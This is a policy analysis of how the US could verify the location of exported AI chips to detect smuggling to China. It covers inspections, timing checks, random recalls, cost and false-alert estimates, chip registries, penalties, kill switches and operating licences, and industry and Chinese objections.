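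The same rule requires licences for controlled chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US and the exporter reports the shipments. BIS could therefore make inspections a condition of a Malaysian operator's licence without waiting for the Chip Security Act's first rule.

### Tracing the paperwork

BIS staff, the exporter's own compliance team or a private auditor could carry out most of the other checks. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes one in which companies would compete to provide audits to BIS's standards, and BIS could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its approved plan.

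The least intrusive method is to trace a random sample of chips through their documents. The auditor compares the shipment with its licence, then checks that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the document that accompanies freight and describes its contents) and the receiving warehouse's records. Certifiers of sustainable commodities use a similar method to show that every company in a supply chain met their standards.

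Document tracing covers the period when chips are switched off, which remote checks miss. In the Taiwanese case, in which servers declared for Japan reached China, an auditor could have asked for a Japanese warehouse's receiving records. But smugglers can forge documents, and chips become hard to trace once a foreign reseller owns them, because the auditor may have no right to see the reseller's records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and think it is most practical for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

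### On-site inspections and the Super Micro case

An on-site inspection is the established way to find out what is in a building. The company first sends the inspectors its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the server racks and the names of the staff who will accompany them. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against those reported to BIS and take photographs stamped with the time and place. They need a reliable list of what should be there, although even without one they would notice if an office were too small to hold the 10,000 chips a company claimed to have in it.

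The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can go wrong. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server builder, including an executive and another senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the inspectors saw relabelled replicas in place of the missing servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. At least one defendant has pleaded not guilty.

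If the account is accurate, the inspectors were checking labels, which are much easier to move than servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the stickers for tampering, test whether the equipment works, and compare the credentials of everyone present with those the company sent in advance. They also suggest using serial numbers only for a first screening, then verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically.

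An inspector could choose a server after arriving, connect a laptop to it and send it a random number to sign. A replica could not sign it by itself, and a real server with another server's label would give the wrong identity. A smuggler might build a replica that sends the number over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen and returns the signed reply. The inspector should disconnect the server from the network first, or time the answer, since a reply from Shenzhen to Johor would take more than 20 milliseconds. A100 chips cannot produce a signed report, so for those the inspector could run a test calculation and check that it runs at the expected speed.

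Inspections of declared sites do not find undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country. For chips, the equivalent would be a registry of all exports, which would let inspectors ask about chips not declared at any site.

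On-site inspections are effective but costly and intrusive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Nvidia says it will continue its own visits after delivery. Those visits can help, but Nvidia's account of what it found at Megaspeed is disputed, which shows why a regulator would want to see the evidence directly.

### Cameras and guided walkthroughs

BIS or an auditor can inspect a data centre remotely by watching video from fixed cameras that film the servers. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

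The main danger is faked video, which software can now generate convincingly in real time. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving each camera a cryptographic certificate to prove which device made the recording, and placing it in view of another camera, so that any tampering with one would appear on the other. They also propose laser scanners to monitor movement around the servers, so that a cheat would have to deceive two different systems. Suitable equipment may be hard to find, since the IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not commercially available.

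In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as holding up a code, going to a particular rack or opening a server. Because the requests are unpredictable, it is harder to substitute recorded or generated video. A walkthrough needs no permanent installation, so auditors can use one at sites without fixed cameras or to follow up an alert from another method.

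A well-made replica can pass for a server on camera in both methods, as the Super Micro allegations illustrate, because a distant auditor cannot pick it up or connect a laptop to it. The auditor could ask to see the server start and produce a signed reply, but the reply might come from a machine elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both video methods as medium.

### Recalling chips at random

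BIS could also use random return requests, in which BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random from a registry and gives each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. Owners who miss the deadline or send a chip that shows signs of tampering would face further investigation.

The number of requests depends on how many chips are missing. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips has gone. Each random request finds a chip that is still there with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* requests do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

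*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 2% of the chips are missing, 149 requests give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table gives the number of requests for other cases.

| Share of chips missing | Requests for a 95% chance | Requests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a given share of missing chips, the total number of chips hardly affects how many requests BIS needs. The formula assumes that BIS might pick the same chip twice, but without repeats the number for 10,000 chips falls only from 149 to 148. The same 149 requests would therefore work for a country with a million chips if 2% of them, or 20,000, were missing. If only 400 chips, the number in the Florida case, were missing from a million, BIS would need about 7,500 requests.

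Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would burden owners little, because data centres already replace faulty chips. This holds across a whole country: at a replacement rate of 0.45%, a million chips would need about 4,500 replacements a year, and 149 requests would add about 3%. But if BIS sent all 149 requests to one owner of 10,000 chips, that would be more than three times the 45 chips the owner normally replaces in a year. Spreading the requests over the year would ease the burden but slow detection. At 12 requests a month, with 2% of chips missing, BIS would wait about four months on average for the first failed request. BIS could also ease the burden by lending owners replacement chips from a reserve.

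A smuggler might meet the 48-hour deadline by bringing a chip back and posting it locally, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier such as DHL to make it harder to send a chip from the wrong country, but the courier would see only the last part of the journey. If a smuggler could retrieve half the missing chips in time, a 2% loss would look like a 1% loss, and BIS would need 299 requests instead of 149. Each retrieval would still involve dismantling a server, crossing two borders and risking discovery.

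Smugglers could also send a replica, or a different chip marked with the right serial number. Embassy staff could detect both by switching the chip on and having it sign a random number, but they would need a compatible server and some training. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Some researchers rate mail-in inspections, in which a chip is sent to an embassy to be checked, as highly effective. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, disagree. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria, according to an interview with Feldgoise in *Should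 We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The report found video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software too insecure. Its doubts about mail-in inspections seem justified, since a smuggled chip could be flown back to be inspected. But these inspections let the verifier examine the chip directly, which remote checks do not, so they seem worth keeping for sites that cannot take part in timing checks.

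### Why the cost estimates differ

Published estimates of the cost of timing checks range from under $1 million in total to as much as $12.5 million a year. Brass and Aarne's summary for IAPS gives the lower figure for setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same research, put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the landmark servers at another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

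The size of the network could explain the difference in cost, because showing that chips are outside restricted countries takes far fewer servers than locating them accurately worldwide. If a worldwide network had 500 servers and cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, each server would cost $5,000 to $25,000 a year. At $5,000 each, 50 servers would cost $250,000 a year, so their total cost would stay under $1 million for nearly four years. A government that only wanted to know whether chips were outside China could therefore expect to pay towards the low end of the estimates.

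In a CSET study, Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. This strongly supports using timing checks widely, although the result may not hold under conditions the simulations didn't cover. Feldgoise also says that timing checks have serious limitations and that inspections remain useful, especially for following up alerts.

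A small inspection program costs little but can miss small losses. IAPS's proposal for export auditors estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detection within six months. At about $3,000 an inspection, this would cost about $2.5 million a year, the same as the low estimate for a landmark network. By the sampling formula, if each of the 420 inspections in six months tested one random chip, they would have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip only if about 0.7% of the chips, or 7,100 in a million, were gone. For the same money, timing checks could test every connected chip each day, which is probably the main reason they did so well in CSET's comparison.

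BIS would also need staff. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could start an auditor programme in two to five months and that running it would take 6 to 14. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 a person, the auditor programme alone would cost $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say that even the full request would not solve the agency's shortage of resources.

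None of these figures fully covers data-centre staff time or the investigation of false alarms. A timing system that wrongly flagged 1% of a million chips would produce 10,000 alerts, and sending an inspector to each at $3,000 a visit would cost BIS $30 million. The total cost of the scheme therefore depends heavily on having a cheaper way than a visit to follow up alerts.

### Which check comes first

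Avellar and Grunewald recommend continuous timing checks as the first line of detection, video for periodic confirmation, and on-site inspections for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. This order makes sense for chips that can reply to timing checks, but other chips need a different starting point, as the table shows.

| Situation | First check | What triggers the next check | Next check |
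|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | Customer's identity, licence papers and registry entry | The buyer cannot name the end user, or the order does not fit its business | No shipment until the exporter resolves the problem |
| In transit or storage | Carrier and warehouse records | Records do not match, or the chip misses the deadline for its first reply | Return requests or a warehouse inspection |
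| Installed and online | Frequent timed replies | More late or missing replies than ordinary faults would explain | A nearer landmark server, then a guided walkthrough |
| Offline, or too old for the update | Random return requests and unannounced inspections | An owner fails to return a chip or refuses entry | A full on-site inventory |
| Passing every remote check | Occasional random inspections | A replica, a wrong identity or a missing server | A full on-site inventory |
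| Rented to remote users | Audit of customer records against running chips | Computing power that no known customer accounts for | Investigation of the operator's customers |

Sites that pass every remote check still need inspections, because someone who had stolen a chip's secret key or taken control of a landmark server would also pass. These inspections can be rare, since few smugglers could do either. They should be unannounced, and inspectors should choose which servers to test after they arrive. In a data centre with 1,250 servers, testing 140 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing if 25 servers, or 2%, were gone.

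Suppose 300 of the Malaysian operator's 10,000 chips stop replying on the same day. Ordinary faults would silence about one chip every eight days, so the landmark server would flag the whole group. The operator says a power supply has failed in one hall. An auditor could ask for a video walkthrough that afternoon, choose several of the affected racks and watch staff open the servers. If power returned and the chips replied within a few days, nobody would need to travel. If the racks were empty, or the operator kept postponing the call, an inspector would go to Johor with a laptop and a list of the 300 identities.

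## What happens after a failed check

If an inspector in Johor finds 300 chips missing from the racks, BIS has good evidence of diversion, but the chips are probably already in China and a location check cannot bring them back. Avellar and Grunewald describe all the methods in their paper as ways to detect violations, and they want investigation and enforcement to follow. The Chip Security Act leaves the Commerce Department to write most of that procedure.

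### From a silent chip to a penalty

The June 2026 U.S. House text would let the department require a report to BIS whenever chip security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted. This is a low threshold, because a broken network cable can prevent confirmation even when the chip has not been diverted. The duty could also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or mislead the mechanism.

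The holder would get a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before anyone had to report the failure. The text does not give a number of days. Missing chips could reach Shenzhen within a week, so shortening this period would rarely stop them. Lengthening it would give a shell company more time to empty its bank account and take delivery of any chips it still had on order. The exporter could hold new deliveries to the site until the operator explained the failed check. An honest operator whose power returned in a few days would lose very little.

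The text also does not specify who must report. It requires the department to ask the public which people the duty should cover and how companies should share the information securely. An honest operator would probably be the first to know about a fault, but a dishonest one would have reason to hide it. Whoever runs the landmark servers would learn of a failure just as quickly. The exporter is an obvious choice because it could lose its licence, but it would have to learn of the failure from one of the others.

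Under Nvidia's own programme, the operator might be the only one to learn of a failed check. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that shows the Commerce Department's auditors which chips a cloud company has and where they are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool's readings go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. But according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, the tool does not give data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. The TecnoAndroid and TechCrunch accounts could both be right if Nvidia hosts the data but lets the customer control access to it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with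 new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what it will do to customers who fail to comply.

Once BIS has a report, it can examine the US exporter's records, ask the operator for an explanation and send an inspector. It can also watch the buyer's next order. Hiding a tracker in a package usually requires a court order, but Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that export enforcement agents sometimes need only administrative approval.

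A case can also move from BIS to another agency. Infobae cites a New York Times report that a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. This sequence does not prove that the contact caused the transfer, but it is a reason to have written rules for handling alerts, particularly when the company that supplies the evidence also sells to the suspect.

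The June text would treat any breach of its rules as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's existing penalties. That law allows a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. If the 300 missing chips cost $30,000 each, the largest civil penalty for the sale would be $18 million. BIS can also revoke licences and issue a denial order, which bars other companies from supplying the named firm with goods covered by US export rules.

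### Who is liable, and where US authority ends

The penalty depends on who broke the rules and where they are. The table follows a diverted chip from its maker to its final user.

| Party | When it would be liable | What US authorities could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or a server builder | It knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the buyer meant to divert the chips | Fine it, prosecute it or restrict its exports |
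| Foreign reseller or shell company | It diverted the chips or helped to do so | Fine it and cut off its supply; arrest its directors only if they travel or another country extradites them |
| Honest operator with faulty equipment | It missed a deadline to report or repair, if the final rule sets one | Penalise the breach or refuse further licences |
| Chinese buyer | It took part in a transfer that US rules forbid | Add it to the Entity List, which restricts its access to US goods |

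A fine has little effect on a shell company that has no assets in the United States and may no longer exist. Denying it further chips is more useful, but its owners can register another company and start again. Officials therefore need to identify the people behind the company.

A failed check has more effect on suppliers, because it can make them liable for a later sale even if they were blameless in the original one. Nvidia may have had no reason to suspect a Malaysian buyer when it sold the chips. Once it learns that 300 of them have stopped responding, it must investigate that warning sign before selling to the buyer again.

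This also gives suppliers a reason to avoid receiving alerts. The ban on deliberate ignorance covers a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. It is less clear whether the ban covers a chipmaker that leaves location data with its customers. The department could remove the doubt by requiring whoever runs the landmark servers to notify both the supplier and BIS.

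### How many alerts would be real

Most alerts will probably be false because few sites divert their chips. Suppose that 500 sites hold controlled chips and 2 of them have sent theirs to China. Both fail the check because their chips answer too slowly or not at all. Some of the 498 honest sites also fail, perhaps because of a broken connection or because the nearest landmark server is too far away.

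If *D* sites have diverted their chips, *H* sites are honest and a share *f* of the honest ones fail, the chance that an alert is real is *D*/(*D* + *fH*). With the illustrative figures, this gives:

| Honest sites that fail | False alerts | Real alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.5 | 2 | 80% |
| 2% | about 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 10% | about 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 50% | about 249 | 2 | 0.8% |

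Even if a check cleared 98% of honest sites, five out of six alerts would be false. If half of honest sites failed, fewer than 1% of alerts would involve a smuggler.

The failure rate therefore affects what an alert can justify. A 17% chance of diversion is probably too low to count as "knowledge" under the export rules, but it is a good reason for a supplier to ask questions. A 0.8% chance justifies little beyond another test. A wrongly accused company would also find it hard to challenge BIS in court, because the June text carries over the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from most of the usual rules on judicial review.

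Grouping chips by site would remove many false alerts. Chips in one building share a power supply and an internet connection, so one cut cable could make 10,000 of them miss a check. BIS should treat that as one case. Grouping also makes unusual losses easier to see. Suppose each working chip has a 2% chance of missing a daily check, independently of the others. At a site with 10,000 chips, about 200 would then miss the check on a normal day, and the number would almost always be between 158 and 242. If 300 of the chips were moved to China, nearly 500 would miss it.

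A site with 100 chips would normally have about 2 silent ones, but 6 would not be very unusual. Its operator could therefore divert 3 or 4 chips without attracting attention. That is 3% or 4% of the site's chips, whereas the large site could hide only about 0.4%. Smugglers who spread their purchases over many small sites would be harder to catch this way.

Repeating the test helps expose small losses, because ordinary interruptions affect different chips on different days, while a missing chip fails every check. On the same assumptions, a working chip has an 8 in a million chance of failing three checks in a row. A chip that has not responded for a week is probably broken, unplugged or gone. BIS could ask the operator to return broken chips to the maker, so that every chip that permanently stops responding is either returned or investigated.

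The same applies to whole sites. Suppose that of the 10 false alerts in the example, 8 came from temporary faults and 2 from permanently slow connections. A second test a week later would probably leave only 4 alerts, 2 of them real and 2 from the slow connections, which fail every time. If half of honest sites failed because of where the landmark servers are, retesting them would produce nearly the same 249 false alerts.

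Sites with slow connections need a baseline record of how they normally perform. An inspector could visit each site when its chips were installed to confirm that they were there, and the landmark servers could record the chips' usual reply times. Officials would then look for changes, such as replies that suddenly took 20 milliseconds longer or a group of chips that stopped answering. This would require up to 249 visits at the start, but officials would not have to repeat them every time the sites failed the distance test.

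A smuggler could try to corrupt the baseline. The operator of a site in Johor could delay every reply to 30 milliseconds from the first day, then move the chips to Shenzhen and keep the reply time the same, because a reply from there to Singapore needs at least about 26 milliseconds by fibre. Officials should be suspicious of a baseline that is much slower than the local network requires, and should periodically reinspect any site whose replies are too slow to rule out China.

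### What a chip registry would hold

An alert is useful only if BIS can connect the chip to a sale, a place and a responsible person. The registry that the June text permits would let BIS do this.

To support location checks, an entry would need more than the location and current user that the June text mentions:

- the chip's serial number and the certificate for its secret key;
- the exporter, the licence or exception, and each later owner;
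- the authorised site and the current end user;
- its status, such as in storage, installed, under repair or destroyed;
- the site's baseline and the results of earlier checks.

The most recent sale is the hardest registry entry to keep accurate. Servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made them, identified them as units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. A server maker's sales records can thus lead investigators to the first buyer, but they may not show who bought the servers next. Avellar and Grunewald would like the registry to include re-exports from third countries, but BIS would need cooperation from re-exporters and foreign governments, and it may not get that everywhere.

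Mistakes in the registry would also produce false alerts. If a Malaysian company lawfully sold 200 chips to a firm in Thailand and nobody updated the registry, the chips would seem to have left their authorised site. BIS could reduce this problem by making registration of the new owner a condition of the sale.

Companies will also worry about who can read the registry. It would reveal where their computing power is, how much they have and whom they buy it from, which would interest competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. The June text applies the Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality rules, which generally keep licence applications and enforcement records from the public. Export filings are already handled similarly. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see them, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform through which accredited auditors could also see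 the relevant ones.

Different users need different parts of the record. A landmark server needs the chip's certificate and the area it should be in, but not its owner's name. An auditor needs the list for the site under inspection, and an exporter needs the entries for its own customers. BIS could also offer a public search that showed buyers of second-hand chips only whether someone had reported a chip missing. This would protect honest buyers, but it would not deter a Chinese laboratory that already knew the chip had been reported missing.

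### Whether more alerts would bring more enforcement

BIS would struggle to investigate many alerts. Avellar and Grunewald attribute its current difficulties with verification largely to a small budget and outdated technology. The $450 million budget request for fiscal year 2027 is more than twice the $191 million that Congress gave the agency for 2024, but Congress may not approve the full amount, and the Act would add only about ten staff.

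The shortage is worst abroad, where most of the inspections would take place. The Center for a New American Security's 2023 report on chip smuggling counted one BIS export control officer, the official who checks foreign buyers, for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have sent more since.

An officer who can visit two sites a week, or 100 a year, would need six weeks to follow up the 12 alerts in the illustrative example. If half of the honest sites failed, there would be 251 alerts, which would take two and a half years. A site that had diverted its chips would then wait about 15 months on average for a visit, and the people responsible would probably have left by that time.

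Good alerts would still make each visit more productive. The table compares them with inspections of sites chosen at random.

| How the officer chooses sites | Diverting sites found per 100 visits, on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.4 |
| From alerts, if half of honest sites fail | 0.8 |
| From alerts, if 2% of honest sites fail | 17 |

A visit prompted by the check with the 2% failure rate is about 40 times as likely to find a diverting site as a random visit, while one prompted by the bad check is only twice as likely. With only 2 diverting sites among the 500, the officer would find both after 12 visits and could then stop. More alerts would therefore bring more enforcement only if most of the new ones were real. BIS would do better to spend money on nearer landmark servers and repeated tests than on officers to investigate avoidable false alerts.

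Private companies could take on some of the work. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where exporters would upload their documents and language models would review them, with accredited auditors doing many of the inspections. But auditors cannot fine anyone, and a case against a smuggler needs evidence that will hold up in court. A small agency's easiest response is to refuse the next licence, which it can do without finding the missing chips or arresting anyone. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts more denied licences but few additional penalties, which is consistent with this.

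### Making chips act on their location

Some proposals would make chips respond automatically to a failed check. The proposed mechanisms include geofencing, remote disabling (a kill switch), and operating licences, which let a chip work only while it holds a valid permit that expires unless renewed. If a check only provides information, every chip keeps running and any response is left to people.

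Geofencing doesn't depend on an investigation, so it could stop a chip on the day someone installed it in Shenzhen. It should make chips less attractive to smugglers, whereas a buyer in China has little reason to mind an alert sent to Washington. But the chip needs evidence of where it is. If it stopped only when it detected a forbidden location, a smuggler could avoid detection by disconnecting it from the internet. An effective geofence must therefore also stop chips that have gone too long without proving their location, which makes it a kind of operating licence.

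Remote disabling lets a person examine the evidence before anything happens to the chip. If 300 of 10,000 chips were missing, officials could act against those and leave the rest alone. But the shutdown command must reach the chip, so a smuggler can defeat it by disconnecting the machine. Chips in honest data centres, which usually stay connected, would be the easiest to turn off.

Operating licences avoid this weakness because a chip stops when it hears nothing. O'Gara and colleagues call the method offline licensing. It could work as follows:

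1. The maker builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip.
2. The authority signs a licence for that chip, which allows a fixed amount of time or computation.
3. The chip checks the signature and the licence's number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. A protected clock or meter in the chip counts down as it works.
5. Before the licence runs out, the owner asks for another. The authority looks at the registry and the latest location checks, then renews or refuses.

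The chip does not have to be online, because the owner can carry the new licence to it as a small file. A data centre cut off from the internet could therefore take part, although it would still need another way to show where its chips are.

The length of the licence determines how long a diverted chip keeps working. If an AI chip has a useful life of three years, one diverted just after receiving a 30-day licence could work for less than 3% of that life. A one-day licence would cut this to a day at most, but a one-day outage at the licensing authority would stop every chip that depended on it. With 30-day licences renewed halfway through, the authority could be down for two weeks before any chips stopped.

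O'Gara and colleagues argue that such controls could benefit foreign buyers. Without them, the US government might restrict sales to an entire country if it feared that chips were being smuggled through it. If the government could find and deactivate diverted chips, companies could continue to sell there. The argument depends on the government relaxing its rules in return, and O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that it might need extremely high confidence before doing so.

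Nvidia opposes building any kill switch into its chips. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches would give hackers a way in, and said, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's objection is strongest against a hidden switch. A licensing system need not be secret, because its design could be published and tested by outside experts.

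Publication would not remove the danger of giving one organisation power over so many machines. Someone who stole the key for a remote-disabling system could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Attackers could also take a licensing service offline and wait for the licences to expire. O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks could cause significant harm if critical infrastructure depends on AI. A hospital or an electricity grid that used the affected chips would need a backup. The US government could also misuse the system, for example by withholding licence renewals in a trade dispute.

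| Design | If the holder disconnects the chip | If an honest site fails by mistake | If the system's security fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that only informs | The chip works and BIS gets an alert | The owner answers questions | BIS may believe false locations |
| Geofencing | The chip stops only if it treats silence as a failure | Its chips may stop | Attackers may stop honest chips or free smuggled ones |
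| Remote disabling | The chip works because the command cannot arrive | Nothing happens unless someone sends the command | Attackers may turn off connected chips |
| Operating licence | The chip stops when its licence expires | Its chips stop unless someone corrects the mistake in time | Attackers may forge licences or block renewals |

False alerts do far more harm when they automatically disable chips. In the illustrative example with a 2% failure rate, a check that only alerts officials would lead them to question 10 honest operators. If each had 10,000 chips and the system automatically refused to renew their licences, 100,000 lawful chips would stop. Officials could review each refusal first, but the agency's limited capacity would again be a problem. A backlog would keep smuggled chips running if licences renewed by default, or shut down honest operators' data centres if they expired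 by default.

The two designs also give smugglers different reasons to attack the chip. A smuggler can escape a check that only informs by unplugging the network cable, though this triggers an alert. To use a chip that needs a license to run, a smuggler must defeat its security, and gets a working chip by doing so. The protections against extracting keys and loading altered firmware would therefore have to be much stronger than a location check needs.

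### Foster's plan for operating licences

Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would require licences to operate advanced chips, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. The present Act would show where chips are but could not turn off diverted ones, according to Infobae.

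Foster has not published a text, and it is unclear whether "connect" refers to the internet or to other chips. If a chip without a licence could not use the internet, someone in China could still run it on a private network. If it could not connect to other chips, it would still work alone, but training a large model would be very difficult. His 2025 plan, as he described it to Reuters, would have kept such chips from starting up.

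Foster's evidence that the technology is ready also covers only part of the plan. He says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the anti-smuggling measures in the Chip Security Act. Those measures are audits, company statements and pings, none of which requires a chip to refuse work. A licence that its holder cannot bypass is harder to engineer than a timed reply to a ping.

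The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch or geofence, but the June text would allow the department to study them. In the assessments due from late 2028, the department would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. If Foster's bill became law before then, Congress would be requiring licences without that estimate.

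## Getting chipmakers, buyers and host countries to comply

A location mandate depends on chipmakers, buyers and host countries, all of which have reasons not to cooperate. For chips in Johor, for example, Nvidia must sign the firmware, the operator must install it and let the chips reach a landmark server, and the Malaysian government must accept a foreign agency reading the results. Of these three, Congress can easily compel only Nvidia. Much of the chipmakers' resistance to the Chip Security Act comes from a fear that foreign customers would buy elsewhere to avoid the checks.

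### The case that the technology is not ready

In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill, Transformer reported. They argued that nobody had tested location checks worldwide or against people determined to evade them. A controlled demonstration provides little evidence of how the checks would work on tens of millions of chips and servers, some of them in data centres with no internet connection. The associations added that Chinese engineers could still rent computing power or travel abroad to use it. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement and standards agency, to review the technology before Congress required it, and more resources for export enforcement in the meantime.

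SIA (2026) repeated the objection the following March, when its president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He said rushing such features into law could damage trust in American chips around the world.

Supporters reply that the technology already exists. The CAIS Action Fund points out that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and that chips already report their temperature and power use. It calls the demand for validation at global scale a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without first deploying it.

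The two sides also disagree about how long the work would take. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two or three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that no such change is needed because Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. The institute campaigns on AI risk and gives money to Transformer's publisher. The work could take as little as six months, according to one IAPS estimate.

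The Catch-22 reply rebuts the demand for global validation but not the complaint about cheats. The government or a chipmaker could give a few hundred chips to teams paid to defeat the check, then publish how often the teams succeeded. That would take months and would not require worldwide deployment. Public accounts of the H100 prototype give no error rates, so the associations are right that Congress is legislating ahead of the published evidence.

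Scale is less of a problem for network traffic than for false alarms. If the system checked 10 million chips once a day with 20 queries each, it would send 200 million queries a day, or about 2,300 a second. Split among 100 landmark servers, that is 23 a second each. False alarms also increase with the number of chips, but people have to sort them out. A sensible launch would therefore start with a few countries and use the first months to measure the failure rate, before anyone faced a penalty.

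The SIA's phrase "on-chip mechanisms" fits Cotton's original Senate bill better than the later House drafts, which accept audits and company statements as well. Those alternatives also address the complaint about disconnected data centres. More enforcement funding would help under any version of the bill, but inspectors would still need location checks to know which sites to visit.

### Beijing's summons and the fear of backdoors

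The first bill had effects in China within twelve weeks. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China to comply with US limits. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

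Nvidia denied the claim within days in a post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. The post was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. Nvidia's processors run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, and the company argued that hackers who found a kill switch could do damage far beyond AI. Governments and companies had hurried to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws that researchers found in ordinary processors, and Nvidia saw no reason for governments to start asking for flaws.

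Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to read what users encrypted with it. Researchers then found faults that let people tamper with the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it.

The post does not discuss location checks for export control, and it accepts optional software that customers control, such as a phone owner's "find my phone" feature. A location check based on a timed reply does not let anyone turn off a chip. But Transformer explains that tracking and kill switches cause the same commercial problem for Nvidia, because overseas buyers who distrust American chips may not care about the difference. The Chinese regulator put both in a single accusation.

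Nvidia's sales in China suffered, but it is hard to say how much the tracking proposals contributed. In August 2025 the White House agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. Four months later, Senator Mike Rounds said after meeting Huang that Nvidia was selling no chips in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) described both companies as still seeking licences from Beijing as well as Washington, so US permission alone was not enough.

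Other causes would have hurt sales even without a tracking bill. Huang said at the time that Chinese customers would not accept degraded chips like the H20, and China was also trying to rely less on foreign suppliers. No law had put a location check in the H20, so the episode is evidence of how suspicion can hurt sales, but much weaker evidence of how buyers would treat a check whose workings they could inspect.

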